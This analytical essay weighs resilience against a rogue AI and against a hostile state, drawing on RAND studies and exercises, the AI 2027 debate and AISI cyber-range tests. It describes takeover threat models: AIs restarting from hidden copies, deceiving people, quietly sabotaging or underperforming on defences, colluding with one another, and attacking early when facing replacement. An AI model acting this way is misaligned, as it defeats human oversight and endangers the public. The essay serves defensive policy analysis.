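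The reserves might have to be much larger than those needed against a rival. After a regional blackout, neighbouring areas can send fuel and engineers, but a worldwide shutdown would leave no unaffected areas to help. It might also last a long time, since Gruetzemacher warns that hidden copies of an AI could start up again once the networks were back. Vox reported that current models already run across several data centres, and that stopping a rogue AI that had spread might mean shutting down large parts of the internet. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines a global internet shutdown, electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions, and specialised AI tools. According to Gruetzemacher, Vermeer found that a complete shutdown would be particularly difficult. Gruetzemacher also says that researchers have studied how to feed people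 after a global catastrophe, but that no state has acted on their work.

Another drawback of making shutdowns less damaging is that leaders would order more of them by mistake. At a threshold of just over 10 per cent, most shutdowns could be false alarms. A rival might even disguise its attack as a rogue AI's, hoping the target would switch off its own grid.

Gruetzemacher's framework also covers accidents. AI systems that trade with one another might set off a chain reaction faster than people could follow, even if none of them were trying to undermine human control. For such cases he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock markets, which he thinks governments could introduce now with little political difficulty. Circuit breakers don't depend on a leader being willing to act, but he considers them generally unsuitable for the most drastic shutdowns, where a false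 alarm would be catastrophic.

### Extinction and control

The harm a rogue AI could do matters to this calculation as much as the cost of stopping it. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND study, examined the worst outcome, human extinction. Its team tried to disprove the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, using nuclear war, pathogens and changes to the climate as test cases. They considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, the scientist on the team, explained the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

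Nuclear weapons did not seem to be enough to kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the team expected some people to survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter, because humans are so numerous and live in so many places.

A pandemic was more worrying. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team could not rule out extinction, but to cause it the AI would also have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves.

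The RAND team thinks ordinary climate change would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. The team's report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, calls mass production of these gases "a true extinction threat" and says it might refute the hypothesis. The report also says AI's possible role is unclear.

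The team concluded that in all three cases, the AI would fail unless it had the goal of causing extinction, controlled the relevant physical systems, could persuade or deceive people, and could keep running without human maintainers. Resilience can make it harder to control physical systems or deceive people, but it doesn't change the AI's goal. As for maintenance, the team argues that the infrastructure AI currently depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died.

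Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says AI would still have to get much better at skills including long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. The article also notes that AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously in ways that resemble the rogue AI people fear.

In Scientific American, Vermeer recommended reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. He argued that these measures would lower the risk of extinction from any cause, which makes them good candidates for no-regrets policies. He opposed halting AI development because people would lose benefits they care about to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe.

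The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies such dangers, replied that the study had used the wrong test, because people who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone. It cited the Netherlands, a country of 9 million that surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. The group argued that an AI that gained control in a similar way could later cause extinction by any method and at any speed, so it would not need nuclear weapons, pathogens or greenhouse gases to work quickly. The group also saw no reason a future AI would limit itself to those three methods.

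Taking control is easier than killing everyone, as the reply correctly points out, and the RAND study does not show that an AI would fail to take control. But the Rotterdam example leaves out much of what made the surrender possible. Germany had an army that could occupy the Netherlands, whereas an AI without soldiers would need robots or people to enforce its orders. The Observatory suggests that an AI could hire people with stolen money, or manipulate public beliefs so that nobody resisted.

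If the Observatory is right, the defences that work best against both kinds of attacker may not be the most important ones. Vaccines and repaired software would do little against an AI that gained power by hiring staff and persuading officials. Reserves would still help against threats of violence. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* describes an AI that kills 1 per cent of the world's population and frightens the rest into submission. A country that could feed its people and keep its hospitals open without the AI's cooperation could more easily refuse to submit.

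## Whether resilience can matter against a far more capable AI

Stockpiles and generators help a country refuse an AI's demands only if the AI has no better way to enforce them than cutting off supplies or power. Some people who take loss of control seriously therefore see little point in resilience. In their view, police and engineers can already deal with a weak rogue AI, and a very strong one would get around any defence. If so, resilience would change the outcome only against AIs of intermediate capability.

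In the earlier model, *b* is the fraction of the loss that a defence prevents if the attacker is a rogue AI. Suppose a defence prevents 0.3 of the loss if the attacker falls inside the band and none of it otherwise. If the chance of the attacker falling inside the band is one in three, *b* is 0.1, as in the worked example. If the chance is one in ten, *b* is 0.03, and the defence is no longer worth its cost against a rogue AI.

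The sceptics are too quick to dismiss weak AIs. An AI that could never take over a country might still close its hospitals for a week, and hardening would reduce that damage. The sceptics' argument is much stronger when the danger is a takeover. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that even powerful, well-behaved AI systems would often fail to stop rogue ones, partly because attacking is easier than defending and people would not trust the good systems enough. He doubts that better cybersecurity or societal resilience would solve this, and thinks the only workable answers may be extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building human-level AI.

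### How wide the band is

In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes a similar band from the defender's side and calls it a "sweet spot". It begins where AI systems can radically improve people's defences, for example by proving that large amounts of software are secure. It ends where they could disempower humanity despite everything people do to stop them. Better defences raise the upper edge, and AI systems inside the band can help build them. But Carlsmith is not sure the band exists. AI systems might become able to disempower humanity before they are much use to defenders, or they might improve so fast that nobody has time to benefit.

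Resilience may stop helping at a lower level of AI capability than the word "superintelligence" suggests. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if they outnumbered people, had more resources and worked together. But if people caught a rogue AI early, while it still relied on them for electricity and servers, it would have very little means of resisting the world's armed forces.

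The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects AI to move quickly from human-level generality to superintelligence. One reason it gives in *The Problem* is that developers can sometimes increase an AI's computing power tenfold by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the birth canal limits the size of human brains. MIRI also expects weak AI systems to be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. If so, the band has no single upper edge, and an AI could be above the band in hacking but below it in long-term planning.

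The transition could also be gradual. Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, study the path from human-level AI to superintelligence as part of a continuum. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts that there will be no discrete "AGI moment" and no clear gap between the arrival of AI that can do expert-level AI research on its own and the large-scale deployment of powerful agents. A gradual transition would give defenders more warning, but without that gap they would have no period in which to build defences with advanced AI before powerful agents were widely deployed.

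### How long AI systems will stay in it

METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", the length of tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts, based on how long they take skilled humans. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its original data showed the longest horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that update, estimated the newer pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. It forecast that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

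If the band covered a tenfold range of time horizons, AI systems would cross it in about a year at the tenfold pace. A hundredfold range would take them two years, compared with almost four at the older pace. A defence that doubled the time horizon an AI needed to win would add only 3.6 months at the tenfold pace.

These figures are only illustrations, since no one knows where the band's edges lie and a score on software tasks is a poor measure of the ability to take over a country. The measurements are also rough, because as of January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. But refitting buildings or rebuilding a power grid takes years, so work on such defences probably has to start before AI systems enter the band.

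The AI may also choose when to attack. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes two kinds of takeover. In the slow kind, an AI works its way into society's systems and strikes when it is ready, by which time it may be well above the band. In a "blitz", an AI that is superhuman at some things but a mediocre strategist attacks early, perhaps from inside the laboratory. The essay cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks, much like Gruetzemacher, that a model facing replacement within months might not wait until it was sure to win.

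Resilience is much more useful against the blitz, but it may also lead an AI to attack later instead. An AI that expects to grow stronger and sees that an attack would fail today can wait, as long as nobody is about to replace it. Deterring it gives people time, which helps only if they use it to make AI systems safer or to improve their defences faster than the AI improves.

### The argument over *AI 2027*

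*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, led to a detailed public argument about these questions. In it, the American company OpenBrain races the Chinese company DeepCent to build superhuman AI. In the version that ends badly, OpenBrain wrongly believes its AI is safe. An AI called Consensus-1 takes control of the world, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

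Buterin replied that July in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He set aside how soon superhuman AI will arrive and whether it is dangerous by default. He objected that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though medicine in the same scenario cures cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

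He then considered defenses against the AI's main weapons. He estimated that a combination of measures already under development could cut airborne transmission of an engineered disease ten- to twentyfold. To counter persuasion, he wanted people to have their own AI advisers, only slightly less capable than the persuader. If time was short, he thought it might be enough to give them to the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions.

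The scenario imagines 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI thinking at 2,400 times human speed. On hacking, Buterin argued that either such a workforce could remove the dangerous flaws from the software that keeps people alive, or superintelligence is much weaker than the scenario assumes. He accepted that attackers would have the advantage while only they had the best tools for finding flaws, but argued that once developers had those tools too, they could find the flaws before releasing the software.

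Buterin did not expect humans to win such a war cleanly. He thought a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already held a powerful position from attacking. This is deterrence by denial, and it works best on an AI with a lot to lose. If the AI values its present position at 90 per cent of the value of complete victory, and failure at zero, it gains from attacking only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent.

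Buterin set three preconditions for his defences to protect more than a small community of hobbyists:

- Many local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control them all.
- Consensus-1 cannot immediately hack and disable the defences of every other country or city.
- Consensus-1 does not control information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

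He thought the first could go either way, depending on whether governments all relied on one supplier or combined local and open-source technology. He acknowledged that his optimism about cybersecurity was unusual among experts.

#### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo's main reply to Buterin, in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), was that the helpful second-strongest AI would not exist. In the bad ending, nobody learns how to make AI loyal to anyone, and he imagines the leading companies absorbing or crushing their competitors during 2028. In the same discussion, Abram Demski added that AI systems would produce all the defensive technology, and that the best of those systems would be allied with one another. If a defence stood in the way of a takeover, they could fail to produce it or produce a poor version.

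This is a good answer to Buterin's dilemma about software. A workforce of 100 million superintelligent copies might be able to write flawless code, but it would have no reason to write it for people it meant to overthrow. Demski also doubted that more competition would solve the problem, because hundreds of companies would still train their systems with similar methods and data.

Tom Davidson thought people might notice the sabotage. OpenBrain's staff could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the AI missed a great idea, this would be some evidence of misalignment, and the staff could train the AI not to hold back. Davidson admitted that the company was unlikely to make this much effort and that it was unclear how much the exercise would help.

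Kokotajlo drew a comparison with OpenAI today, suspecting that if outside experts listed the ten best ways for it to avoid concentrating power, it might be doing none of them, yet people would not agree that this proved bad intentions. A misaligned AI could similarly fund many impressive defence projects and neglect the ones that would stop it. Lukas Finnveden replied that OpenBrain has far more influence over its AI than a few non-profits have over OpenAI, so pressure from the whole company would make a substantial difference. Kokotajlo agreed and said he had been imagining leaders who trusted the AI and a few junior employees who did not. Davidson's test therefore depends on the people in charge being suspicious enough to run it.

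#### How much a six-month lead matters

Kokotajlo agreed that a trustworthy AI could in principle prepare for any particular attack, including one with biological weapons. But he feared that a trustworthy AI six months behind would lose, because the stronger AI could think of a strategy the defenders had missed or sabotage their work. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the lead. Even then, he expected a company that worked to make its AI trustworthy to fall more than three months behind.

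Davidson replied that a six-month delay seems fine because building physical infrastructure takes years, as does an AI takeover. He saw this as a reason for optimism even if only one laboratory solves alignment, and a reason not to merge all the projects into one.

Davidson is more convincing about takeovers that require factories and robots than about those that depend on hacking or persuasion. If time horizons grow tenfold a year, an AI six months ahead has a time horizon about three times as long as its rival's, and the gap would be larger if AI systems were speeding up their own development. Defenders have to obey the law, whereas a rogue AI can take over other people's servers. But *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that defenders may have money, public credibility and the help of the authorities.

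Kokotajlo also argued that Buterin's preconditions might prevent a clean sweep but not defeat. Even if no superintelligence could hack France's power grid, he said, France would still face an army of robots built in both the United States and China. Finnveden noted that the first precondition was supposed to rule out a single AI controlling such an army, and suggested that the American military might buy AI from several companies. Kokotajlo doubted that the government would accept the resulting delay while racing China, especially if it already trusted OpenBrain.

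#### Whether several misaligned AIs would cooperate

Independent suppliers would not help if all their systems were misaligned. Finnveden thought such systems would probably work together to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why none of them would side with people, since a single defector could expose the others. Humans can also use courts and contracts to make promises they intend to keep. AI systems plotting to break the law would have more trouble trusting one another, much as revolutionaries often turn on each other after they win.

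Finnveden favoured offering deals to AI systems but did not think the deals would reliably prevent a takeover. He doubted that people would offer a large share of future resources, and he expected the AI systems to arrange for each of them to keep some bargaining power afterwards. People might also be unable to judge which AI was telling the truth. Davidson conceded that superintelligent AIs would eventually become good enough at making useful deals, while humans might not. He still thought a modest offer could work if an AI gained little from each extra unit of resources.

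#### Whether anyone would build them in time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, questioned whether defensive AI would stay ahead. Some people had developed psychosis after using AI, and he asked where the AI was that could talk them out of it and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even Covid-19 had not led governments to invest massively in fast defences against the next pandemic. The objection is serious because it applies to ordinary dangers as well as to superintelligence.

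Kokotajlo and Buterin both thought that longer timelines would leave more room for defence, and that building a single dominant AI and trusting it to be aligned was dangerous. Kokotajlo also conceded that real events would probably be messier than *AI 2027*, perhaps more like a war than a single clean strike. But he rejected Buterin's general preference for protecting potential victims over stopping attackers, pointing out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, not by giving everyone body armour. He challenged Buterin to write his own scenario, and predicted that the trustworthy AI advisers would arrive too late in it.

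### Limits on a superintelligence

Buterin assumes that defenders have a capable AI on their side. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater (2025) look for defences that would depend less on having one. They hypothesise that even a superintelligence has to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics, and that engineers can build reliable safeguards based on those limits.

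The paper illustrates this with two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message without an AI called AIvan reading it. Alice and Bob add protection as AIvan advances from looking for stored keys to inventing new physics. They keep their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals, use encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and finally turn to a one-time pad.

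A one-time pad combines each bit of the message with a random bit from a secret key. The key bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the transmitted bit is too, whatever the message was. AIvan can therefore learn nothing from the transmission except the message's length, however much computing power it has. This is true only if the key is truly random, stays secret, is as long as the message and is never reused.

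*10 quick takes about AGI* argues that computational complexity theory sets no practical limit on what AI can do, because the theory's results mainly concern methods that must solve every instance of a problem. An attacker needs to break only the particular code it is attacking. This argument applies to the quantum-resistant encryption, which relies on problems that mathematicians believe are hard, but not to the one-time pad.

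AIvan could still try to trick Alice into revealing the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that persuasion is uncertain, risks giving the AI away, and is harder when rules require several people's approval. They aim to make each step take the AI more time, computing or energy and to raise the chance that someone notices, but they do not promise perfect protection. This would raise the band's upper edge without removing it.

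The Existential Risk Observatory welcomed the goal but thought the proposed safeguards were too weak. It noted that some had already failed against human attackers. The Stuxnet malware, for instance, reached computers that were supposed to be isolated from outside networks. Vermeer and Heitzenrater could reply that an imperfect barrier can still slow an attacker. The Observatory's objections about implementation, speed and new science are harder to answer.

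Alice and Bob have one message to protect, whereas a society would have to secure its weapons, food, water, nuclear plants and self-driving cars. The Observatory doubted that people could add enough layers of protection to all of these, or that leaders would try while many remained unconvinced of the danger. It also pointed out that RAND's approach requires experts to test and retest each safeguard, which could take years, too long for a fast transition. Finally, an AI might invent a weapon as new as the atomic bomb was, or push a large object from space towards the Earth. No theorem guarantees that a city would survive such attacks in the way that one guarantees the secrecy of a one-time pad.

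The Observatory nevertheless thought hardening might work against some of the less ambitious attacks. It would have to work before a rogue AI had spread widely. Vermeer found that after that point, even an internet shutdown would probably not stop the AI completely, and that the electromagnetic pulses he examined would risk nuclear escalation.

#### One unprotected route

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* states the problem of coverage as a "single domain theorem", under which an attacker defeats the whole defence if it can win in any one domain sufficient for a takeover.

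Suppose, for example, that there are five such domains and that the defences in each have an independent 90 per cent chance of holding. The chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Improving one domain to 99 per cent raises the total only to about 65 per cent, so a government cannot rely on one excellent defence.

Several layers within the same domain work much better. If each of three layers fails 30 per cent of the time, and they fail independently, all three fail together only 2.7 per cent of the time. Independence is doubtful, though, if one AI can study all three layers and look for a weakness they share.

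How much the theorem matters in practice depends on how many domains are really sufficient for a takeover. The essay rates biology as strongly favouring attackers at present, computing as moderately favouring them, and large-scale persuasion as unclear. It describes these ratings as speculative and the overall balance between attackers and defenders as uncertain.

### A rival with the same lead

Some of these doubts about resilience apply only to misaligned AI, while others apply equally to a hostile state that controls a superintelligence.

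| Source of doubt | Effect on resilience against a rogue AI | Same problem with an equally advanced rival? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of progress | AI systems pass through the band before people finish building defences. | Yes. Construction takes just as long. |
| Size of the lead | The attacker finds weaknesses that the defender's AI misses. | Yes, although threats may still restrain the rival. |
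| No trustworthy capable AI | The AI systems that build the defences sabotage them. | Usually not. The defender may have a weaker but loyal AI. |
| How much needs hardening | The AI gathers strength wherever protection is poor. | Partly. A country can start with its own territory. |

Officials who want to prepare for a rival's superintelligence therefore cannot consistently dismiss resilience against a rogue AI just because progress is too fast or the lead too large. In Kokotajlo's example, France would be in about as much trouble if the army of robots obeyed a foreign government. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) similarly argues that the fundamental danger is the raw power superintelligence would confer, rather than loss of control over it.

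An official could still consistently point to whether the government can trust its own AI. A government facing a rival may have its own AI, perhaps six months behind, that honestly looks for flaws in its software and designs vaccines. If that AI is misaligned too, the government loses this advantage against either attacker. A defence that relies heavily on AI for its design or operation may therefore have a high *a* and a low *b*, whereas a hand-operated switch on the power grid depends much less on whether any AI is trustworthy.

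The possibility of deterrence is another difference, though some threats are hard to believe. One proposal is for states to threaten to disable any rival project that comes close to superintelligence. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, doubts that the United States or China could make this threat credible. Neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and intelligence about the other's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war. A threat to retaliate is more believable, because the attack would already have happened, but only if the victim would still have working weapons.

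Fast AI progress weakens resilience against both a rival's AI and a rogue AI, so anyone who wants to rely on resilience has reason to care about the pace of progress. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes. They do not offer their strategy as a way to slow AI down. If AI systems keep improving about tenfold a year, such a strategy would have to rely on defences that a country already has or can build very quickly. Besides building resilience, Buterin preferred to slow superintelligence, ideally through a treaty on the most advanced hardware. He noted that some of the technology for securing that hardware would also help inspectors verify the treaty.

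## Crisis exercises in which the attacker was unknown

A country under attack may have to decide how to use its defences before it knows who is responsible. RAND built a crisis exercise called Robot Insurgency around this problem. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

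Each run was a two-hour meeting that needed no preparation. Participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the President in a crisis. An expert briefed them, and a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor led the discussion. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world where technology and politics had changed little.

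In the first turn, a cyberattack by an unknown attacker has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks worldwide.

In the second turn, set a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread through digital systems around the world and started taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

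### Responses that ruled each other out

In all four runs, participants discussed who was responsible, because their plans depended on the answer. If China had done it, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would stop China from moving elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks before the AI spread further.

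This conflict is mostly about whether China is the enemy or a partner. The United States could hardly rush forces to the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing for close cooperation. In the earlier worked example, a government unsure of its attacker often did best by splitting its budget between two specialised defences. It can't easily split its response here, because even a partial mobilisation might make China unwilling to help.

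Participants in all four runs thought a back channel to China about rogue AI would be useful if the two governments set it up before a crisis. China could also use the channel to deny responsibility, but it would presumably do that whether or not it was guilty.

Doubt about the attacker can slow a government down. A war-game report by the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), found that participants responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was behind an attack. One participant wanted to "stall for time, yet take forceful action". In RAND's exercise, by contrast, participants said they would favour more aggressive responses, even disruptive ones, if they did not know whether more attacks were coming.

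An example with invented numbers shows how both reactions can make sense. Suppose the government can either mobilise against China or work with China against a rogue AI. The right choice gains 4 and the wrong one loses 6. If *q* is the probability that China carried out the attack, mobilising is worth 4*q* − 6(1 − *q*), which is positive only when *q* is above 60 per cent. Cooperating has a positive value only when *q* is below 40 per cent. Between those figures, the government should wait. But if waiting loses 1 because of further attacks, that range disappears, and the government should act on whichever explanation it thinks more likely, even if it is only 51 per cent sure.

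Resilience makes waiting less dangerous because it limits the damage from further attacks while investigators work. The reserves of food and fuel that could let leaders order a shutdown earlier would also let them delay retaliation until the evidence was stronger.

Knowing who the attacker was would not end every disagreement about how to respond. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build human-level AI within a year. The scenario involved no attack, and participants knew the programme was China's, but they still disagreed. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with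 China.

### What participants would do whoever was responsible

Participants in Robot Insurgency also looked for "no-regret" options, meaning responses that did not depend on knowing who the attacker was. They wanted to harden critical infrastructure and military systems, including command and communications, and to isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised. They also wanted plans for neutralising dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

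This is a weaker standard than the formal no-regrets test, which also requires a measure's benefits to outweigh its downsides. Smith and colleagues report that participants expected their emergency measures to have serious social and economic side effects, but did not know how large these would be and asked for estimates. Hardening a power station's software would probably pass the formal test, but isolating a data centre that hospitals rely on might not if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

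The government also lacked much of what it would need to carry out the listed actions. Participants did not know which infrastructure was most vulnerable, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors. They doubted that the United States could shut down robots and other connected machines on a large scale, and wanted ways to switch off only the riskiest ones. That would require help from the machines' makers and operators, some of them abroad. Some participants suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, in case an attacker had already compromised the software. Two groups also discussed how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

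They disagreed about whether to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Some thought the threat might justify it, but others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis.

By the second turn, the agents had spread so far that many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. They wanted backups for finance, food and health care, since the existing systems might be beyond recovery. One group said the AI had probably compromised ordinary telecommunications too, so officials would need a separate, trusted way to talk to companies and allies. Participants in every run wanted to strike back at the AI but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

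Isolating data centres and hardening networks therefore help most before the agents spread, when the government is least likely to know that it faces a rogue AI. This strengthens the case for measures that do not require knowing who the attacker is, but only if they are already in place or can be carried out quickly. Participants stressed the need to build resilience before a crisis.

### Requests that recur with other attackers

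If people facing very different attackers ask for the same things, those things are good candidates for shared defences. Two other sets of exercises help make this comparison.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) describes a RAND exercise in which someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI. The virus causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which senior officials played cabinet members. They faced criminals who were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards appeared, and governments lost the leverage they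 had over FlowGPT's developer.

| Exercise | Source of danger | Size | Main requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot Insurgency | Unknown, then a rogue AI | 4 runs, 50 people | Fast analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks; resilient infrastructure; a response plan |
| Viral Uplift | An accident, then rival weapons programmes | 10 runs, 119 people | Disease surveillance and early warning; monitoring the spread of weapons; intelligence |
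| European exercises | Criminals | 3 runs, 15 to 20 people each | Agreed thresholds for a crisis; reviews of cyberdefences; independent evaluation of AI |
| Two Moonshots | China's AI programme, with no attack | 6 runs | Better knowledge of advanced AI; a framework for working with AI companies |

The most common request was for better information. In each exercise, participants wanted to know what an AI system could do, who had it, or how far the damage had spread. European officials, like the Americans, found that they did not know how exposed their infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first. They also spent time debating whether they were in a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one.

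Hardening comes up whenever the attack is digital. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) also recommends more resilient infrastructure and more AI expertise in government. When the crisis was a pandemic, participants put disease surveillance first. According to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly, the Viral Uplift exercises suggested that containing advanced AI capabilities was probably infeasible, and participants consistently prioritized resilience, including medical countermeasures.

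Some requests in Robot Insurgency make sense only against a rogue AI. Participants wanted experts who could work out its motives, a way to communicate with it, and rules of engagement for fighting something that exists mainly in cyberspace. But they also wanted ways to deter China and others from taking advantage of the chaos, so a government facing a rogue AI would still need some of its specialised defences against rivals.

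Participants in different exercises may ask for the same defence even if it doesn't suit both a rival's AI and a misaligned one. In every run of Robot Insurgency, at least some participants argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled cyberattacks. A related issue came up in a US Army exercise set during a 2027 cyber war, which included executives from 14 technology companies. Breaking Defense reports that Brandon Pugh, principal cyber adviser to the Army Secretary, asked whether human involvement should vary with the situation, since a country under heavy attack might accept more risk. Giving AI systems more freedom could help against a fast-moving state, but it is much riskier when the defender's own AI may be misaligned.

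Many exercises name the attacker at the start, so participants don't have to work out who is responsible. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) describes one held on 21 July 2026, in which members of Congress worked through a Taiwan crisis where China used AI to attack American infrastructure. CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the organisers' own account of the exercise, notes that in the same month OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For about a week before that, nobody knew who was responsible for the attack.

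### How much the exercises can show

Robot Insurgency is good evidence that attribution would shape a government's response, because the finding came up in all four runs despite their very different participants. Eleven of the 12 people in the third run were analysts, while all 11 in the fourth were current or former officials. Requests that came up in only one or two runs, such as those for trusted communications and plans for public messaging, have much less support.

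Four runs are very few, and the participants were not a random sample of people who might handle a real crisis. Smith and colleagues mostly invited people who worked on AI policy, had shown an interest in it, or came from agencies it might affect. People attending an exercise about advanced AI may have suspected a rogue AI sooner than a real cabinet would. RAND's analysts identified the key issues from notes and their own observations, and did not measure how strongly each participant held a view.

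The script also matters, because the research team deliberately emphasised loss of control and had investigators identify the culprit within a week. The scenario specified that the agents had already spread worldwide, which largely explains why participants doubted that anything would work. RAND wrote both turns in advance, so a group that ordered excellent defences in the first turn could not find out whether those defences would have worked.

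Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, warns that news media treat scenarios like these as evidence of the threat. He was criticising AI companies' own planning for a catastrophe, but the warning also applies here. The 26 deaths in Los Angeles are fictional and are not evidence of how likely such an attack is. Girven, who works on RAND's exercise series, describes its aim as "not prediction but preparedness". His team had run 52 exercises across nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

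Smith and colleagues planned to repeat Robot Insurgency, either letting participants attribute the attack quickly or assuming the country had already invested in protecting its infrastructure. Comparing those runs with the originals could show how much quick attribution changes people's decisions. RAND's scenario writers would have to decide how well the protection works, so the exercise could not test that.

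## Tests of AI attackers and of hardened software

RAND's exercises could not show whether protected infrastructure would withstand an attack, but researchers can run an AI model against a network and see how far it gets. A model that can take over a company's network can do so whether a state directs it or it acts on its own. So for attacks that start outside the network, a single experiment can help estimate both *a* and *b*, the fractions of the loss that a defence prevents against a state and against a rogue AI.

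Such tests leave out part of what each attacker could do. A hostile state can send operatives to bribe a technician or carry a device into a building, and a rogue AI may already have a login that the victim's staff gave it.

### Attacks on simulated networks

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of its hardest test so far, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has stronger security than AISI's earlier test networks, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models took over the target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

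Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. It was only in April that AISI reported the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

AISI turned off the safeguards that normally limit what these models will do. This makes the result less informative about what ordinary customers could do with the models, but not about attacks by states or rogue AIs. A state could remove the safeguards from a model it had stolen, and a developer's filters would not apply to a rogue AI running on other people's computers.

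A bigger limitation is that the network had automatic protection on its machines but no security team or AI responding to intrusions. According to Zorz, AISI had also switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The software updates dated from before September 2026, so the test does not show how a fully updated network would have fared.

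Other features of the test probably made the attack harder than a real one. Zero Energy had no real users to make mistakes, and none of the old equipment that accumulates in most organisations. AISI also thought the model could do better with a larger budget or a human steering it.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of the model on 226 challenges involving real, current software and hardware. Irregular is a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the challenges labelled easy, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. Neither model solved any in the top category, "elite", and Irregular found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets".

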